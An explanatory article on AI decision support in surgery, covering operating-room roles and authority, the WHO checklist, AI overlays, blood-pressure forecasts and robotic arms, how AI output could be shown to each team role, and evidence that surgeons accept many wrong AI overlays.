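# AI Decision Support in the Operating Room: Who Should See What, and Who Decides

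## Who decides what in an operating room, and what does AI now show there?

Decision support is software that gives clinicians information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient while they decide what to do. In the operating room, it can mark the live video of the operation, show numbers that forecast a fall in blood pressure, or follow the steps of a procedure. *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in May 2026 neurosurgeons in London removed a large tumor from a man's pituitary gland while an AI system marked nerves and blood vessels on the video. The pituitary lies at the base of the brain, beside the optic nerves and major arteries.

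The same month, surgeons and engineers at King's College London and several other hospitals published *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). They expect AI to spread information more evenly through the team, and they warn that staff may then lose track of who is in charge. They argue that the surgeon should remain the chief decision-maker and that each team member should receive AI output in a different form. The chain of authority, which determines who may decide, who may direct others and who may stop an operation, was already complicated before AI arrived.

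### The team

An ordinary operation under general anesthesia involves six roles, though one person may fill two of them. Some operations need more; heart surgery, for example, adds a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. Titles and customs vary between countries and hospitals.

| Role | Watches | Decides | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The organ, the vessels and the instruments | Where to cut, in what order, and whether to change the plan | Any step, or the whole operation |
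| Assistant (a second surgeon or a physician assistant) | The same field, often while holding the camera | How to hold tissue and aim the camera, within the surgeon's instructions | Their own part; otherwise they ask the surgeon to pause |
| Trainee (a doctor learning surgery) | The same field | Details of the steps that the surgeon hands over | Their own part; otherwise they ask the surgeon to pause |
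| Anesthesiologist | Heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing, depth of anesthesia | Drugs, fluids, ventilation, and whether the patient is fit to begin | The start, and the surgery itself if the patient becomes unstable |
| Scrub nurse | Instruments, sponges and needles on the sterile table | Which instruments are ready and whether they are sterile | Closure of the wound while a count is wrong |
| Circulating nurse | Equipment, records and specimens outside the sterile area | Supplies and documentation | The start if a checklist item fails, and closure while a count is wrong |

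The surgeon leads the procedure. *Evolving surgical teams* describes surgeons as the primary decision-makers and leaves final responsibility for the patient with the surgeon or, in some situations, the anesthesiologist. But the surgeon does not choose the anesthetic drugs, and an anesthesiologist who reports that the patient's heart is failing expects the surgeon to stop cutting. The two nurses rank below both doctors but have a narrow veto. Before the surgeon closes the wound, they count every sponge, needle and instrument and compare the total with the starting count. If a sponge is missing, the team looks for it, even if that delays the surgeon.

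One hospital introduced that veto after its records showed that a third of children having an appendix operation did not get their antibiotic at the right time. Its director of surgical administration, who was also a pilot, wrote a short checklist and had nurses place a metal tent over the scalpel when they laid out the instruments. The surgeon could not begin until the nurse had confirmed the checks and removed the tent. The nurse could delay the start of the operation but gained no general authority over the surgeon. According to Shortform's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a summary of a book on checklists, 89 percent of the appendicitis patients had received the antibiotic after three months, and all of them had after ten months.

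What people can contribute also depends on what they can see. Until the 1980s, there was little room around the incision, so the rest of the team could see and do less than the surgeon. Keyhole surgery let the whole team see what the surgeon sees, on a monitor connected to a camera inside the body. According to the King's College paper, this gave nurses more skilled work and assistants a more active part. Robotic surgery then moved the surgeon from the bedside to a console. Both technologies changed who had information and who could anticipate the next step, but nobody rewrote the rules about who decides.

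Teams that work together often develop a shared mental model, a common understanding of what is happening and what comes next. A scrub nurse who knows a surgeon holds out the right instrument before the surgeon asks for it, and adjusts to a different surgeon the next day. The two may never put any of this into words. *Evolving surgical teams* suggests that AI could help by telling everyone which step the operation has reached, but that if people talk to each other less as a result, they may also come to trust each other less.

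### Deference, and the checklist that was meant to limit it

The weakness of this arrangement is that staff can find it hard to speak up, meaning to voice a safety concern to someone of higher standing. A nurse may notice that the surgeon is preparing the wrong knee and say nothing because the surgeon seems certain, or mention it once, quietly, and let it drop. Surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-makers can cause catastrophes by failing to address their colleagues' concerns, according to the King's College paper, which describes no particular case. It does cite research in which teams with poor, unstructured communication had more complications and deaths after surgery. That association cannot show how much of the harm came from silence, because a badly run hospital may have both poor communication and poor aftercare.

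Between 1990 and 2010, the United States had more than 9,000 surgical "never events", such as operations on the wrong patient or body part, and objects left inside patients. The article *Surgical checklists* reports that 6.6% of the patients died, 32.9% were permanently injured, and malpractice payments came to $1.3 billion. Most of these mistakes can be spotted without surgical skill. For example, anyone in the room who knows which knee hurts can stop an operation on the wrong one if they speak up and the surgeon listens.

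*Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) traces the surgical checklist to the study of a series of air accidents in the 1970s. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign for safer surgery. According to *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance*, the campaign named poor communication among operating-room staff, unsafe anesthesia and preventable infection as major influences on patients' outcomes. Its main product was the Surgical Safety Checklist, which has 19 items divided among three pauses. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* lists better teamwork and the prevention of never events among the checklist's original purposes.

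The WHO (2009) checklist manual specifies who must be present at each pause. The first pause, before anesthesia, requires only a nurse and the anesthesiologist, so the first check can fail without the surgeon in the room. The surgeon joins them for the second pause before the first incision and the third before the patient leaves. At the third pause, the nurse confirms aloud the name of the procedure, the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, and the labels on any specimens, and reports any equipment problems. The surgeon, anesthesiologist and nurse then discuss their concerns for the patient's recovery. This script makes it much easier for a nurse to report a missing sponge, because the nurse doesn't have to interrupt anyone to do it.

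Researchers from the WHO and from the surgeon Atul Gawande's group at Harvard compared patients before and after eight pilot hospitals introduced the checklist. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a paper from a Chilean hospital, repeats their finding that major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. That paper and *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance* both put the fall in deaths at 53%, but the two rates imply 47%, the figure in *Surgical checklists*. The later death rate was about 53% of the earlier one. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of other improvements in the same hospitals, or of the extra care that staff take while researchers are watching.

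Health authorities still acted quickly. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* describes a National Patient Safety Agency alert that gave hospitals in England and Wales until February 2010 to adopt the checklist. The earlier studies that *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reviews found that teams often completed the list only partly, and that the most common obstacle was resistance from individual members, particularly attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge. The checklist limited these doctors' authority, and an AI display meant to embolden junior staff will probably meet the same resistance.

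### Four kinds of AI output

What AI now contributes during an operation can be sorted into four kinds, by how much of the decision each leaves to a person: information, prediction, recommendation and action by a robot.

Information describes what is in front of the team now. Eureka, a portable system from Japan, colors different tissues on the live video so that the surgeon can tell what to protect from what to cut. Such a computer-drawn mark on the video is called an overlay. Channel 103's *Surgeons in UK use new tool powered by AI for first time* reported that Eureka's developers, who are doctors, trained it on thousands of surgical videos, and that surgeons first used it on a patient in the UK in June 2026, during a bowel operation on a woman in her 60s. In London North West University Healthcare's *Eureka moment for surgeon*, her surgeon, Kapil Sahnan, compared it to an "extra arm."

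The London pituitary system mostly belongs here too. Researchers outlined the vessels and nerves by hand in hundreds of videos of earlier operations, and the software learned from those outlines to estimate where hidden structures were most likely to be. In The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (2026), its technical lead, Sophia Bano, said it was meant to help recognize anatomy, instruments and contact with tissue in real time. But it also highlighted areas where the surgeons could safely remove tumor, which is advice. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported in *World-first* that, according to the hospital, the patient was the first to undergo live AI-assisted brain surgery. The operation saved the man's sight, but one successful case doesn't show whether the surgeons would have done as well without the overlay.

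Other programs supply information about the procedure as a whole. At a surgical institute in Strasbourg, a research group ran several neural networks at once during gallbladder operations to recognize the current phase, track the instruments and label the anatomy. BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room* presents this as a demonstration that the networks could run fast enough for live surgery. Some hospitals also point cameras at the room. *3 Ways AI Is Rewriting the Rules of OR Efficiency*, from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, describes software that logs when surgeons, anesthesia staff and others come and go, which managers use to find delays.

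The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product for anesthesiologists, predicts low blood pressure (hypotension). It analyzes the pressure wave in an artery and produces a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning that hypotension is more likely in the next few minutes. Such a forecast is harder to check than a colored patch that labels tissue, because a surgeon can look at the tissue underneath. An anesthesiologist can't check the forecast when it appears, and if treatment prevents the fall in pressure, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

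With a recommendation, the software indicates what to do. GoNoGoNet divides the picture during gallbladder surgery into zones where the surgeon may dissect ("go") and zones to stay out of ("no-go"). According to *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors* (Khalid, Laplante and colleagues, 2023), it aims to prevent bile duct injuries. Eureka also colors tissue on the screen, but its colors only identify a structure and leave the surgeon to work out what to do, whereas a green zone in GoNoGoNet indicates where the surgeon may dissect.

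Last, AI can control a robot. In the mildest case, it only moves the camera. ScoPilot, a feature of the Maestro surgical robot, uses AI to keep a steady view of the operation, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it for sale, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Receives FDA Clearance for ScoPilot™ on Maestro*. AI is also being tested on a robotic arm that touches the patient. Chinese University of Hong Kong's *AI-Assisted Cholecystectomy Study* is a first-in-human trial with ten gallbladder patients that began in June 2026. The surgeon operates from a console while the AI runs a separate robotic arm, within preset safety limits, to pull tissue aside and place clips on vessels and ducts. Clipping the wrong duct is one of the serious injuries of gallbladder surgery. The university had already tested the technology on live animals, and *CUHK's newly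 created embodied intelligence platform* calls the arm a potential "third hand" for the surgeon.

Sources disagree about how autonomous surgical robots are. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) uses a six-level scale. At Level 0 a person does everything, at Level 2 a person hands the robot specific tasks, at Level 4 the robot makes decisions under supervision, and at Level 5 it works unsupervised. Jacobs, a surgeon, places robot-assisted surgery at Level 4. The King's College paper describes surgical robots as still "human in the loop", with only limited autonomy on single tasks. This means that a person must approve or carry out what the AI proposes.

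The disagreement shrinks when laboratory results are separated from hospital practice. Jacobs's example is a gallbladder removal that a robot performed autonomously in 2025. The research that Medical Brief covered fits that description. A robot completed its part of the procedure on all eight gallbladders without human help, but the organs came from pigs and were outside the body, so there was no breathing or circulation and no patient to harm. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing gallbladders from live pigs, but a senior surgeon steered them from a console. Among systems used on human patients in late 2026, the Hong Kong arm is close to the most advanced, and it corresponds to Level 2.

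AORN's *Association of periOperative Registered Nurses Releases New Evidence-Based Guideline* (2026) lists what AI already does around surgery: documentation, medication alerts, preoperative assessments, decision support, management of resources, and the reading of ultrasounds and X-rays. According to The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients*, the FDA has authorized at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as it had through 2022. That number covers all of medicine, and authorization allows a device to be sold but doesn't show that anyone uses it, so the total doesn't measure routine use in surgery.

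Of the systems above, hospitals can buy the blood-pressure index and the camera control for use in ordinary care. Surgeons first used Eureka and the pituitary system on British patients only this year. GoNoGoNet's zones and the Hong Kong arm are in trials. *Evolving surgical teams* concludes that AI has had a limited impact on surgery so far and attributes this to small training sets, often only dozens of cases. Eureka and the pituitary system drew on hundreds and thousands of videos, which suggests that small training sets are becoming less of a constraint.

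### A gallbladder removal with two AIs in the room

Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is a good example because it is common, its worst error is well understood, and several AI tools already target it. Working through small incisions, the surgeon must cut the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder. The main bile duct, which drains the liver, runs close by, and in an inflamed abdomen the two ducts can look alike. Between 0.3 and 1.5% of patients suffer a bile duct injury, according to *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, IHU Strasbourg's registration of a trial that tests an automatic reminder during the operation.

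The accepted safeguard is the Critical View of Safety. The surgeon clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder and the liver, frees the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver behind it, and confirms that only two structures enter the gallbladder before cutting either one. Surgeons often don't fully meet this standard.

The first AI in the example comes from a trial in Toronto. In University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, ten surgeons or surgical fellows are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and each performs five operations. According to the listing on ClinicalTrialsFinder, those with AI use two models. GoNoGoNet overlays safe dissection zones in green and unsafe ones in red, and DeepCVS gives text feedback on the three criteria of the Critical View. Expert surgeons who do not know which operations used AI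 then review the recordings and judge whether the surgeon achieved the Critical View.

The trial was still enrolling in mid-2026. It is too small to show whether the colors prevent injuries, because at the usual rates 50 operations would produce less than one bile duct injury in total. It can measure whether surgeons follow the safe procedure more often.

Suppose the same patient is also connected to a blood-pressure predictor like the Hypotension Prediction Index, shown on the anesthesiologist's monitor. (The Toronto plan includes no such device.) Halfway through the dissection, the predicted risk of low blood pressure rises. The anesthesiologist can give a drug or more fluid without asking anyone. But the team has inflated the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room for the instruments and has tilted the patient head-up, and both can contribute to a fall in pressure. Letting out some gas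 or leveling the table might be the better remedy. Either would spoil the surgeon's view while the surgeon is trying to tell one duct from another, so the anesthesiologist cannot make that decision alone.

Both tools can cause errors through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). A surgeon commits the first kind if GoNoGoNet colors the main bile duct green and the surgeon, who might have hesitated over an unmarked image, cuts. An anesthesiologist commits the second if a patient is slowly losing blood, the predictor's number stays low, and the anesthesiologist notices the trend some minutes later than they would have without the predictor.

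Lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system with AI for ear, nose and throat surgery, may involve errors of commission. One plaintiff alleges that the system misled the surgeon into injuring a carotid artery, which led to a stroke. The FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events involving the device's AI, but The Week notes that such reports are not designed to establish causes. It remains unclear what part the AI played or whether a more skeptical surgeon would have caught the error.

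Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because staff stop responding to alerts after exposure to many that are false or need no action. If the predictor sounds six times in an hour and the pressure holds each time, the anesthesiologist may silence the seventh alarm without looking up, even though it may be real. A designer can spare the staff's attention by making the alarm less sensitive, but the alarm is then more likely to miss a real event, which can lead to errors of omission.

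In Toronto, a research coordinator runs the models, whose colors appear on a single monitor in the operating room. The surgeon can ask to switch between models or turn them off, but while the colors are showing, anyone with a view of the monitor can see them. The assistant, the trainee and the scrub nurse may all notice a red patch under the tip of the surgeon's instrument.

That may improve their shared mental model, depending on whether they know what the colors mean and how often the colors are wrong. It also puts nurses in a new position during the dissection. The WHO checklist gives them scripted moments to speak before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and an incorrect count gives them a reason to delay closure. The dissection falls between those points, so a nurse who sees red and wants the surgeon to stop can point only to a color on the screen that the surgeon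 can also see.

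## What would it mean to show AI output differently to each role?

In the Toronto trial, the whole room can see the colored zones at once. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes a more ambitious kind of AI and a different way of sharing its output. It predicts that future operating rooms will have a "co-pilot" that uses video, patient records and other data to work out what the team could do next.

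### The surgeon chooses, then the team gets instructions

Under their proposal, the AI lists several options for the next step of the operation. Each option comes with the probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain that probability is. The surgeon selects an option, modifies it if necessary and carries it out. The rest of the team receives instructions only after that, though the paper doesn't specify whether the surgeon or the software sends them. In the group's view, this order makes liability clearer and restricts operational information to the "core decision-makers", which keeps the chain of command clear.

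Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gallbladder is badly inflamed and the AI estimates a 93% chance of a good outcome if the surgeon continues the dissection, with an interval from 70% to 98%. For removing only part of the gallbladder, a recognized way to avoid the dangerous area, it estimates a 90% chance, with an interval from 86% to 93%. A surgeon who looks only at the two estimates would continue, but one who also looks at the intervals may prefer partial removal because its lowest plausible figure is much higher. The assistant and the nurses would see none of these figures and would learn only which operation they were now doing.

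Such numbers are also hard to produce. Surgeons tend to choose partial removal when the gallbladder is in bad condition, so patients who had it may have done worse partly because they were sicker. A model trained on their records without adjusting for this would rate partial removal too low. The King's College group hopes to address this with causal AI, methods meant to estimate what would have happened to the same patient under a different choice, but acknowledges that they need further development before they can handle real surgical data.

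The group gives three reasons for keeping the decision with a person, and none of them is that surgeons are better forecasters. On the contrary, it expects AI to outperform surgeons at predicting what will happen during an operation. Its reasons are these:

- While people still work in the operating room, liability for an error is ambiguous. The fault could lie with the human, the algorithm or the manufacturer.
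- AI that learned from past cases will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and procedures that nobody has done before.
- Surgeons generally have the best access to what is going on in the operation and the best understanding of it, and authority in the room is built around them.

Liability, the AI's limits in unusual cases, and the surgeon's better grasp of the situation all support having a person decide, but they give much less support to hiding the AI's output from everyone else. A hospital could settle who is liable by naming the decision-maker, even if others can see the screen. If the AI makes a mistake in an unusual case, extra viewers might help catch it. The surgeon understands the anatomy better, but the anesthesiologist knows more about the blood pressure.

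The better argument for restricting the output is the King's College group's warning that showing the AI's decisions to everyone at once could disrupt the team's hierarchy and communication at a critical moment. The group adds that judging such decisions takes substantial expertise. During heavy bleeding, for example, one person might reach for a clip while another prepares for open surgery because each has read a different line of the same list. The group's plan therefore relies on the surgeon to judge the list, although surgeons may accept wrong advice. The paper cites evidence that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that the shortfall is greatest in decision-making tasks.

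### Two aims in one paper

In the paper's conclusion, the group asks for a different presentation for each role, "to maintain a clear chain of authority", but leaves out the step in which the surgeon chooses first. Prokar Dasgupta, an emeritus professor who helped conceive and supervise the paper, recently performed the UK's first long-distance robotic operation, according to King's College London.

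Showing AI output differently to each role means giving people information that suits their job, rather than sending them instructions after the surgeon has chosen. For example, a scrub nurse's screen might show that the operation will probably reach the clipping stage in four minutes. The nurse could then prepare the clips without waiting for the surgeon's order.

Elsewhere, *Evolving surgical teams* goes further, calling for AI that empowers people other than the surgeon, "allowing them to speak up by presenting data-driven evidence". It also welcomes anything that tells the whole team what is happening and what may come next. The paper's summary tables contain the same split. One table treats the spread of information as a way to empower team members and recommends automated ways to share more of it, while another lists a diluted chain of authority as a problem and recommends distributing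 information by role.

The two aims are partly compatible. Everyone could see which step the operation has reached and what usually follows, while only the surgeon sees the options and their probabilities. That would help the team anticipate, but it would do little for a nurse who wants the surgeon to stop, because the name of the current step is not evidence about the decision itself. The paper does not specify which outputs only the surgeon should see.

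Diabetic Foot Online's *Who's in Charge of the OR?* (2026), a blog post that recommends the paper, takes it as a case for openness and praises the idea of an AI co-pilot that "democratizes information across the team". The paper's discussion of ethics describes that same effect as a threat to the surgeon's authority.

### Content, timing, form and permission

Showing AI output differently to each role can mean four separate design choices. A hospital could vary what each person sees, when they see it, what form it takes, and what they may do about it.

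Each role could see different information. *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery* (Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical operating room in which everyone wears augmented-reality glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view. The surgeon might see a three-dimensional model of the anatomy, while the anesthesiologist sees detailed trends and alarms and the scrub nurse sees the remaining instrument counts or when the next antibiotic is due. Everyone would see important changes in the patient's condition. The paper grew out of a seminar of 24 researchers in Germany, and it treats how to separate what one role needs from what the whole team needs as an open research problem.

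The timing of information can vary even when only one person uses the display. OR-Pad, described in *A high-fidelity prototype of a sterile information system for the perioperative area*, is a tablet in a sterile cover, kept near the surgeon. Its software recognizes the current situation in the operation so that the surgeon needs to touch the screen less often. The King's College procedure also depends on timing, since the team hears the plan only after the surgeon has settled on it.

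The same fact can be presented as a colored patch, a number, a sentence or a sound. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, argues that explanations should suit the surgical role and that uniform ones are counterproductive. It also advises against dense tables of numbers during an operation. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three forms of explanation with perfusionists: a decision tree, a table of probabilities, and a description of what would have to change for another action to be right. The perfusionists liked the decision tree best, though only eight took part and clinical experts had written the "AI" recommendations by hand. Still, the King's College list of options and probabilities looks more like the table than the decision tree they preferred.

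Permission to act covers who may follow, change or silence the output. The King's College group would restrict voice commands to privileged users, partly so that nobody sets off a robot by accident. A hospital could likewise let a nurse see a blood-pressure forecast but let only the anesthesiologist silence its alarm.

A chain of authority mostly governs who may act, so a hospital could show AI output widely and restrict only who may act on it. Keyhole surgery already works this way, since everyone can see the surgeon's view but the surgeon still decides where to cut. Unlike a camera picture, however, an AI recommendation favors a particular choice. A surgeon who rejects an option marked 93% in front of five colleagues may feel obliged to explain why when there is no time to do so. Whether that pressure is harmful depends on how often the AI is right when the surgeon is wrong.

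### Three arrangements in the same operation

The gallbladder removal with two AIs shows how these choices can combine. The surgeon's instrument is close to a red zone, and the predicted risk of low blood pressure is climbing. In this version, an imagined co-pilot also offers three options: continue, let out some gas and wait, or switch to open surgery. The table gives one plausible version of each arrangement.

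| Role | Surgeon-first distribution | Shared display | Role-specific display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Zones and options, at once | Zones, options and pressure forecast, at once | Zones and options, at once; a short notice if the pressure risk passes a set level |
| Assistant and trainee | Plain video; instructions after the surgeon chooses | The same as the surgeon, at once | Zones, at once; the plan after the surgeon chooses |
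| Anesthesiologist | Pressure forecast, at once; the surgeon's plan afterwards | The same as the surgeon, at once | Forecast and its likely causes, at once; the current step; a notice if open surgery becomes likely |
| Scrub nurse | Which instruments to hand over, after the surgeon chooses | The same as the surgeon, at once | Instruments that may soon be needed, before the surgeon chooses |
| Circulating nurse | What to fetch, after the surgeon chooses | The same as the surgeon, if the screen is in view | Equipment that may soon be needed, before the surgeon chooses |

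**Surgeon-first distribution** gives the team a single plan. Nobody acts on an option the surgeon has rejected, and staff counting sponges don't also have to interpret probabilities. If something goes wrong, the record clearly shows who made the decision. It suits decisions about anatomy that the surgeon must make within seconds.

Separate displays are awkward to build for keyhole surgery, because the assistant holding the camera needs the video and the nurse follows it too. The hospital would need a colored version for the surgeon and a plain one for everyone else. A closed robotic console makes this easier, since the surgeon already looks into a separate viewer. The King's College paper does not settle whether the anesthesiologist is a core decision-maker. The table treats the anesthesiologist as one for blood pressure, and so leaves the forecast on the anesthesia monitor.

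If only the surgeon sees the AI's output, probably only the surgeon will check a wrong suggestion. Suppose GoNoGoNet colors the main bile duct green and the surgeon believes it. The assistant, who sees an unmarked picture and a surgeon who seems confident, may still recognize the duct. But the assistant has no way to know that the software contributed to the decision, or that it rated another option almost as highly.

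A spoken briefing could repair some of this. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes the StOP? protocol, in which the surgeon pauses to summarize progress, explain the next steps and bring out any concerns. Analyses of audio and video from operating rooms have linked its use with better communication and better awareness of the case, but surgeons who adopt it may already have been better communicators. The briefing would at least let the team hear the reasons for a plan while there was still time to object. It would not help in a sudden emergency, when the surgeon can't stop.

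AI output may also go to surgeons first by default, because developers ask surgeons what they want. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 53 surgeons on five continents about the usefulness of five AI functions. Developers cannot learn from a survey of surgeons what a scrub nurse or an anesthesiologist would want from the same software.

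**A shared display** lets several people notice the same error and saves them from having to ask what is going on. Banks and McKeran had pairs of people run a simulated process plant with either shared or separate displays. The shared displays helped pairs maintain their performance when faults arose, because the partners needed less complicated discussion to understand the fault and agree on a response. An operating-room team faces a similar task when blood pressure drops and the cause might be the gas, the tilt of the table, the anesthetic or hidden bleeding.

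Medical evidence on shared screens comes mainly from emergency care. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* reviewed 58 aids for use during resuscitation and similar work, and found that only ten were designed for teams. In simulations, screens for the whole team improved teamwork and task performance, but the review found no evaluations in real workplaces.

Kusunoki, Sarcevic and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing Design Tensions*, compared a single team display with separate displays for each role. Over eight months, they worked with 39 clinicians in seven roles at an American children's trauma center, using design workshops, interviews and simulated emergencies. They came to prefer one display for the whole team, shown on two wall monitors, but found that it needed safeguards against bias from the team's hierarchy. Even a shared screen may mainly reflect what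 the senior doctors want on it.

Their work also shows how hard it is to predict what each role needs. In the first simulations, the emergency physicians, scribes, team leaders and doctors who examine the patient disliked a panel about care before the patient reached the hospital, so the designers removed it. In later workshops the clinicians decided that the panel was important, and the designers restored it in a more compact layout. Nobody marked that part of the screen as unhelpful in the last simulations. A better layout had settled a disagreement that at first looked like a reason to give each role a separate screen. However, members of a trauma team often come together at short notice and work on the same urgent problem for 20 or 30 minutes, whereas a surgical team divides its attention over a much longer period.

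Sharing everything can overload people, and the clearest evidence of this comes from outside medicine. *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999), a study for the US Air Force, put 18 pairs of volunteers through an air-defense simulation. In each pair, an intelligence officer identified approaching aircraft and an air commander decided which to shoot down. In six pairs, the partners could only talk to each other. Another six pairs sat with their monitors side by side, so each person could see the partner's whole screen. The last six had an extra panel showing only the critical information from the partner's screen. Each pair played with up to three, six and nine aircraft at a time, and lost points when hostile aircraft reached the base.

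With three aircraft, the type of display made no difference. With six or nine, pairs who saw the extract lost the fewest points, and pairs who saw the partner's whole screen lost the most, even more than pairs with no shared display. The result suggests that a full shared display would do the most harm when the operating team is busiest. But the players were mostly young adults recruited at a university, and there were six pairs in each group. Neither player outranked the other, so the experiment could not show whether a junior person would use the extra information to challenge a senior one.

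In an earlier experiment that Bolstad and Endsley describe, teams did worse while they could see each other's full displays. After the researchers removed the shared displays, those teams did better than they had before, and better than teams that had started without them. The full view had slowed them down while teaching them how their partner's job worked. Surgical teams might therefore train with a full shared display and operate with a leaner one.

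**A role-specific display** resembles the extract that worked best in the air-defense game, as long as it also shows each person what they need from other people's work. The anesthesiologist has to prepare for changes in the surgery, for example, so a screen showing only blood-pressure data would be too narrow. Seelam and colleagues included a live feed of surgical events in their sketch of an interface for perfusionists, beside the patient's data and the recommendations.

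Showing each role different output can also reveal to one role what the AI has advised another. If the software warns the scrub nurse that instruments for open surgery may soon be needed, the nurse learns that it has rated open surgery as likely before the surgeon has chosen. Designers can prevent this only by giving up the early warning, which is one of the main benefits of role-specific display.

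Role-specific displays typically fail by leaving team members with different pictures of the operation without their realizing it. Suppose the surgeon is notified only when the blood-pressure index passes 85, and it hovers at 80. Then only the anesthesiologist sees the rising risk, and only the surgeon sees the red zone. The two facts together might justify a pause even if neither would alone, but each person may assume that the other has seen both. Zachmann and colleagues want staff to be able to rearrange their own displays during the operation without hiding anything critical. Somebody would have to decide in advance what is critical, and a low threshold would bring back the overload.

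Job titles are also a rough guide to what a person needs. *Beyond Role-Based Surgical Domain Modeling* (2025), a paper on recognizing individual staff in operating-room recordings, argues that intelligent systems should account for each person's part in the operation and for how the work changes depending on who is on the team. A scrub nurse on a first shift with a surgeon may rely on a prompt about the next instrument, while one who has worked with that surgeon for ten years may find it distracting.

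### What tests with operating-room staff have measured

At least one hospital has used a mixture of role-specific and shared displays in real operations. Saver's *Interactive surgical playbook expands OR team synergy* describes ExplORer Surgical, software that six surgeons at a hospital in Indiana used for procedures such as hernia repair and gallbladder removal. Each team member had a tablet showing information for their role, and a master display showed everyone the progress of the case. The surgeon defined the steps in advance. During the operation, one designated person moved the master display forward, while the others could look ahead on their own screens. The surgeon kept control of the plan, but the staff could prepare without asking.

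ExplORer was mostly an electronic checklist with data analysis attached, so it didn't test what happens when an AI recommends something risky. A surgeon at the hospital said people needed about six weeks to get comfortable with it. In the study that followed, *What delays your case start?* (Athanasiadis, Monfared and colleagues, 2021), three observers used the software to record what caused delays between the patient's arrival in the room and the start of surgery. The study did not compare role-specific screens with a common one, and the company that made the software funded the researchers.

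*Process Mining Dashboard in Operating Rooms* also found that technical, clinical and managerial staff had different priorities when ten of them ranked the features of a dashboard that tracks patient flow. It concluded that the dashboard should be flexible. These differences are a reason to try role-specific displays, but they can't show that anyone works better with one.

Only one study compared a general display with a role-adapted one for operating-room staff, and it is a master's thesis. For *Evaluation and Redesign of Data Visualization in Operating Room Management Systems*, Reichart (2026) interviewed eight experts, then designed a general dashboard and three role-specific versions. Eight participants thought aloud while doing tasks with the prototypes, then rated them on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The general dashboard averaged 86.6 and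 the role-adapted ones 94.4. Participants also felt that the adapted versions gave them more relevant information at a glance, and 62.5% preferred them.

Five of the eight participants (62.5%) preferred the adapted version, and three preferred the general one. If all eight had chosen by tossing a coin, five or more would have picked the adapted version about 36% of the time. The average usability scores differ by 7.8 points. Moving one answer by one step on the questionnaire's five-point scale changes the score by 2.5 points, so the gap is about three steps per person. Both averages are high, so staff evidently found the general dashboard easy to use as well.

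The larger difficulty is that a management dashboard helps staff coordinate the operating rooms, not decide where to cut. Someone who misreads it may cause a delay that they can usually correct, but a surgeon who trusts a wrongly colored duct may injure the patient within seconds. Reichart measured ease of use and preference, but reported no measure of whether anyone noticed false information, spoke up, or responded faster in an emergency.

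A usability score can rise even as safety falls. Removing the dissection zones from the scrub nurse's screen would make it cleaner and probably easier to use, but the nurse could no longer see a red patch under the surgeon's instrument. A usability questionnaire would measure only the first effect. Seelam and colleagues make the related point that usability alone is not enough for AI in safety-critical work, because results also depend on whether people can recognize the system's limitations and recover from them.

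Measuring harm to patients directly would take a very large trial. If a role-specific display halved bile duct injuries, from 1% of patients to 0.5%, a trial would need roughly 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. Simulation is more practical. Zachmann and colleagues propose a multi-user virtual-reality operating room as a first step toward testing personalized displays. Researchers could add wrongly colored zones and false forecasts to the simulation, assign teams to each of the three arrangements, and measure how many errors each team catches and how long it takes.

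## Does the surgeon's review catch the AI's mistakes?

Surgeon-first distribution makes the surgeon the main check on the AI's advice, and sometimes the only one. This arrangement is safe only if surgeons reject most wrong suggestions without rejecting too many good ones. Most of the evidence on whether doctors can do this comes from outside surgery, but a 2026 experiment tested this with surgeons, on gallbladder removal.

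### What surgeons did with wrong overlays

Morais, Godbole and colleagues showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not real AI output. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of their paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, the surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Their decisions were right 65.4% of the time.

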